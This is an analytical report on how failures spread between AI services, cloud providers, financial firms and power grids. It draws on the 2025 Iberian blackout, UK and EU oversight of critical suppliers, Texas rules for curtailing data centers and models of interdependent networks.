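Keeping a second AI service ready, as is usually advised, works only if that service has enough spare capacity. Suppose three AI companies handle 60, 25 and 15 units of traffic, and each is running at 70% of its capacity. If the largest fails, the other two can take about 17 more units, so they would overload once 29% of the failed company's users switched to them. If either of the smaller companies fails, the largest could take all its users with capacity left. The risk of a spreading overload therefore comes mainly from the largest company, whose users are also the most likely to see no need for a backup.

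The overlapping outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok on 3 September 2026 are the most likely real case of correlated failure. Tiwari (2026) reports in *Global AI Blackout* that US users submitted more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT. The AI Downside suggests that people leaving one service may have overloaded the next. It also reports complaints about Google's Gemini, which would fit that explanation.

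None of the companies has blamed a surge in traffic. A surge isn't needed to explain OpenAI's routing error, but Xinhua gives no cause for ChatGPT's later errors, and Claude and Grok users looking for an alternative could have caused them. Only traffic figures could show whether they did, and the companies haven't published them.

On 23 November, a service that could switch between Claude and ChatGPT would have kept working, because Claude's errors ended at 11:08 UTC and ChatGPT's began at 15:50, according to IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 23 November 2026* (2026). The gap of almost five hours also makes it unlikely that users switching from Claude caused ChatGPT's errors. Sometimes users can switch to another model from the same company. The AI Downside reports that on 3 September, Claude's Sonnet model kept working while the larger Opus model returned errors. On 23 November, however,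 Claude's errors affected every model that Anthropic listed.

Businesses find it harder than individuals to switch AI providers. A person can open another chatbot in seconds, but a company has to connect its software to the second model in advance, test its existing instructions on that model, and obtain enough capacity. If many companies wait until the day of an outage to request capacity, they will compete for the same chips.

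### What regulators fear

Financial regulators have so far been more worried about attacks than about accidents. In August 2026 the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, warned the G20's finance ministers that frontier AI (the most capable models) could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk (FSB, 2026). He called this the "most immediate concern" for the financial system and asked firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" (Martin, 2026). The argument is that AI makes it easier to find flaws in software, and a flaw in widely used software exposes every firm that runs it. A successful attack would spread much like CrowdStrike's faulty update, but the attacker could time it to do the most damage.

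The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warns that cyber and operational risks have "risen significantly" and that AI is tying financial firms more closely together through common technologies and providers. It also calls the UK financial system resilient. According to the AI Consortium's minutes, trouble from an outage at a provider could spread between firms within minutes, while trouble from a mistake shared by many firms' models could spread slowly and go unnoticed until someone compared the firms. The minutes record members' opinions and include no measurements.

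Regulators couldn't inspect a cloud company just because banks used it, so Britain and the EU each passed laws that let them. In Britain the Treasury names "critical third parties", and the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA then oversee the services those companies sell to financial firms. The first four were Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*), and oversight began on 13 July 2026. Nikhil Rathi, who runs the FCA, justified the decision by saying that "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system". On 17 November the Treasury added five more suppliers, including BlackRock and Bloomberg (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

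Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), financial supervisors published their first list of critical suppliers in November 2025. The 19 suppliers include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They also include Equinix and Digital Realty, which own data centers, so the supervisors can look at buildings as well as software. No company on the list has AI models as its main business.

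This leaves a gap, at least formally, because supervisors can examine the cloud provider that runs a model but not the model's developer, unless the developer is also on the list. Banks remain responsible for checking their suppliers, and 81% of the firms in the UK survey relied on vendors' assurances and contracts when they bought AI. The London outage came only 14 weeks after oversight of Google began, which is too soon to judge whether the regime works.

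According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), an industry group simulated disruption at a global cloud provider in October 2026, and the Bank of England will include frontier AI in its 2027 stress test. The test will examine how firms and the wider sector restore services. An exercise across many firms can show whether their plans all rely on the same fallback, which a single bank's plan can't show.

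### Whether people and older systems can take over

This concern may be premature. Tom Mutton of the Bank of England told MPs that firms rated roughly 70% of their AI workloads as low-impact, according to a UK Parliament transcript. Most AI agents in UK finance support decisions that people still make, so if the agents stop, people can carry on, though more slowly.

A hospital can also keep an open-weight model, which anyone can download, as a backup on its own servers. The Bank of England noted in its November report that these models have become more capable. They help only if the hospital has already set one up and has enough hardware on standby. An open-weight model hosted in the same cloud region as the main model gives very little protection.

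Large clouds may also fail less often than the computer rooms they replaced. Suppose ten banks each ran their own systems and were each down for ten hours a year, and all moved to a cloud that is down for four. Every bank is better off. But a customer with cards from two of these banks would go from about 41 seconds a year without a working card, when both banks happened to be down at the same time, to four hours. Each bank sees its own improvement and has little reason to count this loss, so someone other than the banks has to count it.

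People become a weaker fallback for AI as they get out of practice. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics where doctors had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one such growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and wasn't randomized, so another change, such as in the mix of patients, may explain the drop. If AI use did cause it, doctors' skills declined within months, and an outage would leave patients with doctors who were worse at the task than before the clinic adopted AI.

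Companies that cut staff after adopting AI may not have enough people to take over during an outage. If AI answers 600 of the 1,000 calls a call center receives each hour, and the owner has cut staff to the number needed for the other 400, an outage as long as ChatGPT's on 25 November would leave about 2,600 calls unanswered. In the UK survey, 16% of firms already used agents for automated customer communications, and 34% either used them or planned to.

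Agents that act on their own can also leave work half done. *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), from Dubai's financial regulator, the DFSA, lists "complete unfinished work and reconcile outcomes" as a separate part of recovery. If an agent stops halfway through a batch of refunds, staff or a second AI service would have to find out which customers it paid before continuing. In the UK survey, 46% of firms already had agents that execute actions within set rules.

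Premise 5 is well supported for cloud services in banking, where customers can lose access to their money within minutes. It is weak for AI models at present, because few critical services would fail within a day without them. It will become stronger if firms let AI agents handle payments or keep cutting the staff who could take over, though the UK survey suggests that letting agents handle payments is still rare.

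## Whether failures spread between power, computing and other services

Premise 6 is that failures can pass between power, computing and the services that use them. Some of this is routine, since any blackout stops trains and lifts. The harder question is whether a grid failure can stop computers or telephones whose loss then makes the grid failure worse. This feedback requires each failure in the chain to cause or worsen the next.

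| From | To | How it would happen | Clearest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Data centers | Backup power fails or runs out | A Google site in London, October 2026 |
| Data centers | Grid | Sudden load loss raises voltage and frequency | Virginia, July 2026, without a blackout |
| Grid | Phones and internet access | Batteries at cell sites run down | Spain and Portugal, April 2025 |
| Computing | Grid control | Operators lose alarms or readings | Ohio, August 2003 |
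| Phones and data links | Grid control | Operators lose contact with distant equipment | Wind farms in central Europe, February 2022 |

### How rising voltage blacked out Spain and Portugal

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 tested more of the links between power, computing and other services at once than any other recent event. About 55 million people lost power, according to *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026). A panel of 49 experts investigated the blackout for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. ENTSO-E's press summary, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), describes it as the first blackout on the European grid caused by excessive voltage.

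A power line raises the voltage around it when lightly loaded and lowers it when heavily loaded. Shortly after noon, power on the Spanish grid began to swing back and forth. The operator, Red Eléctrica, reconnected ten lines, cut exports to France and switched off some of the reactors that absorb reactive power. These steps calmed the swings, but each also raised the voltage.

Spain had little capacity to bring the voltage back down. Only ten conventional power stations were controlling voltage, and some of them absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. Wind and solar farms absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. When a farm tripped, it stopped absorbing reactive power and the lines carried less power, so the voltage rose at the remaining farms.

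The main losses came within half a minute:

1. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada tripped on high voltage and disconnected 355 MW of wind and solar power.
2. At 12:33:16, another 727 MW tripped in Badajoz.
3. At 12:33:17, 928 MW tripped across five provinces.
4. From 12:33:18, voltage rose sharply and generators disconnected in a cascade. Frequency fell because supply was vanishing.
5. At 12:33:21, protective equipment opened the lines to France, and by 12:33:24 the peninsula was dark.

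Until 12:33:18, the voltage on Spain's main lines was below the legal maximum of 435,000 volts, about 1.09 pu. Some plants tripped anyway because their owners had set the protection to trip below the required voltage limits. The panel could not establish why most of the 928 MW tripped. Virginia's data centers have a similar weakness because their protection settings are uncoordinated.

The step most like data center load loss came near the end, when frequency fell and automatic equipment disconnected customers to save the grid. Bialek explains that this worsened the overvoltage, because the disconnected customers had been absorbing reactive power and the lines carried even less power without them. A later analysis found that blocking the disconnections would not have prevented the blackout.

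The blackout in Spain shows that losing demand can aggravate a voltage cascade, but not that it can start one, because generators disconnected first. No account attributes the blackout to data centers.

If a region lost data centers and generators at the same time, the lost demand and lost supply would partly cancel, and frequency might barely change. Both losses would still reduce the power flowing through the lines and raise the voltage, so an operator who watched mainly frequency would get little warning of the voltage rise.

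### Phones, payments, hospitals and data centers

When the power failed in Portugal and Spain, traffic lights, trains and card terminals stopped at once. Mobile data lasted about two hours and calls about four, according to Beck Peccoz (2025) in *Portugal and Spain blackout and its recovery*, a talk for ESpanix, which runs sites in Spain where internet networks exchange traffic. Small data centers failed in the following hours, but hospitals, airports, the water supply and all but one of the main data centers kept running.

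Batteries accounted for most of the difference in how well phone companies kept service running during the Iberian blackout. Broadband Breakfast's *Iberian Blackout Highlights Gaps in Telecom Network Resiliency* (2025) reported that the Portuguese company MEO, which had invested heavily in batteries, kept large parts of its network running. More than 90% of another operator's subscribers lost service for over 24 hours. Emergency calls depended on the same batteries. Portugal's regulator found that access to the emergency number was severely restricted on fixed lines but worked wherever at least one mobile network was up, according to Lusa's *Anacom calls for better public warning in future blackouts* (2025).

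Traffic at four large internet exchange points fell by 33% to 70% within minutes, then settled at its usual night-time level, according to Hohlfeld's *When the Lights Went Out*. Traffic fell because homes and offices had lost power, while the equipment at the core of the internet was still working.

The exception came hours later, when backup diesel generators at one major data center began to fail and parts of the building lost power. Hohlfeld and his colleagues found that the failure at this one building disturbed global internet routing more than the national blackout had. This is the clearest case of a regional blackout causing a service loss at a large data center. It supports premise 4, but at only one site, while many others kept running.

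Fuel was the common weakness. Filling stations had no power for their pumps, and tankers were stuck in traffic jams. One small data center in Madrid kept its only generator running with fuel from employees' cars, and had 20 minutes of fuel left when the grid came back. Police escorted a water company's tanker through the jams. Software played no part in these cases, in which the failure spread from the power grid to roads and fuel supplies and then back to backup power.

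During Spain's 2025 blackout, payments failed mostly in shops. The number of payments and cash withdrawals fell by about 55% compared with a similar Monday (Banco de España, 2025). The central payment systems had backup and kept working, but many merchants had none, according to *The impact of the 28 April 2025 blackout on Spain's payment systems* (Cremades, Esandi and Pérez, 2025).

Spending also fell in places that never lost power. BBVA Research found that card spending by its customers dropped 41% in the affected areas and 7% in the Balearic Islands, the Canary Islands, Ceuta and Melilla. It attributed the smaller drop partly to digital services based on the mainland. CaixaBank Research also found that online spending fell outside the mainland, and gave mainland servers as the probable reason. Neither traced the drop to a particular server, so the evidence only suggests that a service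 loss spread beyond the blackout area.

Deaths are harder to attribute to any one link in the chain of failures. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimates 167 extra deaths in Spain over the following two days, with a range of 28 to 300, and reports no increase in Portugal. Konstantinoudis and Riou could not explain why the effect differed between regions.

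### When the operator orders data centers off the grid

Data centers may need to disconnect from a grid that is short of power. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) gives ERCOT three ways to bring this about.

| Power | Who is covered | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Order to run on backup or cut demand | New or expanded sites above 75 MW whose backup can serve at least half their demand | ERCOT gives reasonable notice and uses nearly all its market services first |
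| Disconnection while utilities are cutting off customers | Transmission-voltage customers connected after 2025, except critical industrial sites and critical gas facilities | Utilities consult the customer where feasible |
| Paid reductions | Volunteers of at least 75 MW that don't already cut demand in response to prices or sell another grid service | At least 24 hours' notice |

The state's utility commission can lower the 75 MW threshold. Almost all of the roughly 5,700 MW of large loads operating in Texas in February 2026 must have connected before the year began, so the second power doesn't apply to them unless they reconnect. A data center paired with its own power station still has the duty. In July 2026 the commission decided that emergency cuts at such a site can exceed the capacity of the paired generator, according to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located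 data centers* (2026).

Many data centers could therefore be ordered off the Texas grid together. An ordered disconnection is less disruptive than an uncontrolled one, mainly because it comes when supply is short, so the drop in demand helps restore balance. ERCOT also knows roughly how much demand will disconnect and can spread it out. A line fault could disconnect 3,200 MW, the present load-loss limit, in under a second. Spread evenly over half an hour, the same loss would be about 107 MW a minute, and power stations would have time to adjust.

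Ordering data centers to switch to backup power moves some of the risk from the grid to computing services. If 40 sites try to start their generators and each independently has a 2% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 55%. A heat wave could make several fail together. A site whose backup covers only half its demand has to shut down the rest of its load.

Spain's 2025 blackout is a reason for caution about cutting demand in an emergency. Doing so is the right response to a power shortage, but it can be the wrong one when voltage is already too high, and both problems can occur within the same minute.

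### Whether grid control depends on the cloud or AI

Computing has already contributed to one very large blackout. In August 2003, the control-room alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working, and operators didn't realize it for more than an hour. During that time the utility lost several major power lines. The US-Canadian task force on the blackout listed the failed alarms among its causes. The software ran on the utility's own computers, so a cloud outage would not have caused that failure, and moving to the cloud might have avoided it.

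Losing a data link is usually less serious, because much grid equipment runs by itself. When a cyberattack disabled modems on the satellite company Viasat's network in February 2022, the manufacturer Enercon lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines in central Europe. The turbines kept generating power under automatic control.

US security rules have kept the power grid's most important control systems out of the public cloud. As of 2025, NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection standards required a utility to show who could access the specific machines that run its major control systems, which is very hard to do with rented computers in someone else's building. The standards didn't explicitly forbid using the cloud. Since January 2024, revised standards have made it easier to store protected information about the grid with a cloud provider, and NERC began work in 2023 on rules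 for wider use of the cloud.

This protection covers the control room but not everything around it. Utilities commonly buy email, customer apps and crew scheduling from outside suppliers. An outage like Microsoft's in November 2026 could slow repairs by making it harder to dispatch crews, though crews can fall back on radio and phones. No utility seems to have reported such a delay, but utilities have little reason to publicize a small one. The big cloud outages of 2025 and 2026 don't appear to have impaired any grid's operation.

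Grid operators have so far used AI mostly for planning. PJM announced in April 2025 that it would use Google's AI tools to process requests to connect new power stations. Losing those tools for a day would delay paperwork. An outage would matter more if operators came to rely on AI to choose their next action during an emergency, when they would have no time to work it out by hand.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal is the best available test of whether lost communications slow repair. ESpanix had a satellite phone for emergencies, but it was useless because everyone ESpanix might have called was offline. Even so, Portugal restored its grid in 12 hours and Spain in 16, which Beck Peccoz called unexpectedly fast. ENTSO-E's panel included communication in its recommendations for restoring a grid, but it did not report in its summary that poor communication delayed this restoration.

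### The theory of linked networks

Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly sorted dependencies between infrastructures into four kinds. A physical dependency is a need for something delivered, such as electricity, and a cyber dependency is a need for information. A geographic dependency arises when infrastructures are in the same place, and logical dependencies are all the others, such as those involving prices or human decisions. The three also described escalating failures, in which trouble in one infrastructure worsens a separate failure in another or makes it harder to repair, as when blocked roads delay fuel deliveries.

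*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in Nature in 2010) is the best-known mathematical treatment of how failures spread between networks. It models a network of power stations and a network of computers, in which each station is paired with one computer and the two depend on each other. A station or computer works only if its partner works and it still belongs to the main connected cluster of its own network.

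Suppose nodes are linked at random, with k links each on average, and an accident removes some of them. A single network keeps a main cluster as long as the surviving fraction is above 1/k. For two linked networks, the threshold is much higher:

critical surviving fraction = 2.4554 / k

With four links per node, a single network holds together until it has lost 75% of its nodes, but two linked networks collapse after losing about 39%. The main cluster of a single network shrinks smoothly to nothing, while in the linked pair about 31% of nodes still work just before the threshold and none do just after it.

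Working through their equations for a loss of 45% shows why. Some of the 55% of nodes that survive the initial accident are cut off from the main cluster, which leaves 46% of all nodes working. In a single network, the failures would stop there. In the linked pair, the partners of the failed nodes fail too and cut off others, so the working share falls to 35%, then 28%, 21%, 11% and finally zero.

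The result depends heavily on the assumption that every node relies wholly on its partner and fails the moment the partner does. In practice, a data center has batteries and generators, and a power station can run for hours without a cloud provider. *Interdependent Networks* (Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2010) relaxed the assumption that every node depends on the other network and found that the abrupt collapse becomes gradual when few enough nodes do.

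The model also leaves out how electricity flows through every available path, which can overload lines far from the original fault. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2017) compared the model with more realistic simulations. In all but the most extreme case, tying a grid more closely to its communications network made the grid less vulnerable, because operators could use the information to stop a cascade. The theory shows that linked networks can collapse abruptly under certain conditions, but engineers still have to find out whether a given pair of networks meets them.

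Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, mapped about 20,000 European substations and linked them to 552 buildings that house internet exchange points. Removing the 5% of substations most central to the grid directly cut power to only 0.1% of the exchanges' sites. But once the grid broke into islands, between 9% and 52% of the sites lost power, depending on whether islands with enough power stations kept running.

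The range is wide because the model ignores how power flows and which plants are running. It also only covers failures that spread from the grid to the internet, so it can't show internet failures affecting the grid in turn. Its treatment of backup power is still useful. If every building has 12 hours of fuel, the minimum in a common industry standard, all the blacked-out buildings stay online for 12 hours and then go offline together. The real blackout was less disruptive than the model predicted. The model had 13 exchanges that operate only from Spain going offline, but eight data center operators kept their Iberian sites running.

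Shreedhar and colleagues also tested where internet traffic goes when sites fail, by withdrawing routes on the live internet. When a simulated cascade took down four metropolitan areas, between 7% and 40% of the addresses they monitored in each area were first rerouted to another of the four. A nearby backup site is often on the same failing grid.

### One full loop

For failures to come back round, each of these steps would have to follow from the one before.

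| Step | Has it happened? |
|---|---|
| 1. A line fault makes data centers drop thousands of megawatts | Yes, in Virginia |
| 2. The surplus or high voltage trips power stations and blacks out a region | Not from data center load loss. High voltage tripped power stations in sequence in Spain |
| 3. Backup fails or runs out, and computing stops | Yes, at one major data center and several small ones in the 2025 blackout |
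| 4. People outside the blackout lose services | Probably, on a small scale, on Spain's islands |
| 5. Utilities lose phones or software and repair the grid more slowly | Conjecture. Phones failed in 2025, but nobody has measured a delay |
| 6. The longer blackout exhausts more backup | Conjecture as part of a loop |

The evidence for premise 6 is therefore strong for failures that spread from the grid to other services, and weak for failures that spread from those services back to the grid. Nobody has recorded a complete loop. Steps 2 and 5 are the weakest. Step 2 is weak because grid operators plan against it and can calculate how close they are to it, at least for frequency. Step 5 is weak because it depends on which suppliers hundreds of utilities and their contractors use, and there is no public list of those suppliers.

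If step 5 did happen, the harm would depend heavily on how long the blackout would otherwise have lasted. Suppose lost communications added two hours. Data centers with the minimum 12 hours of fuel could keep running if the blackout grew from four hours to six, but if it grew from 11 hours to 13, those that could not get a fuel delivery would shut down.
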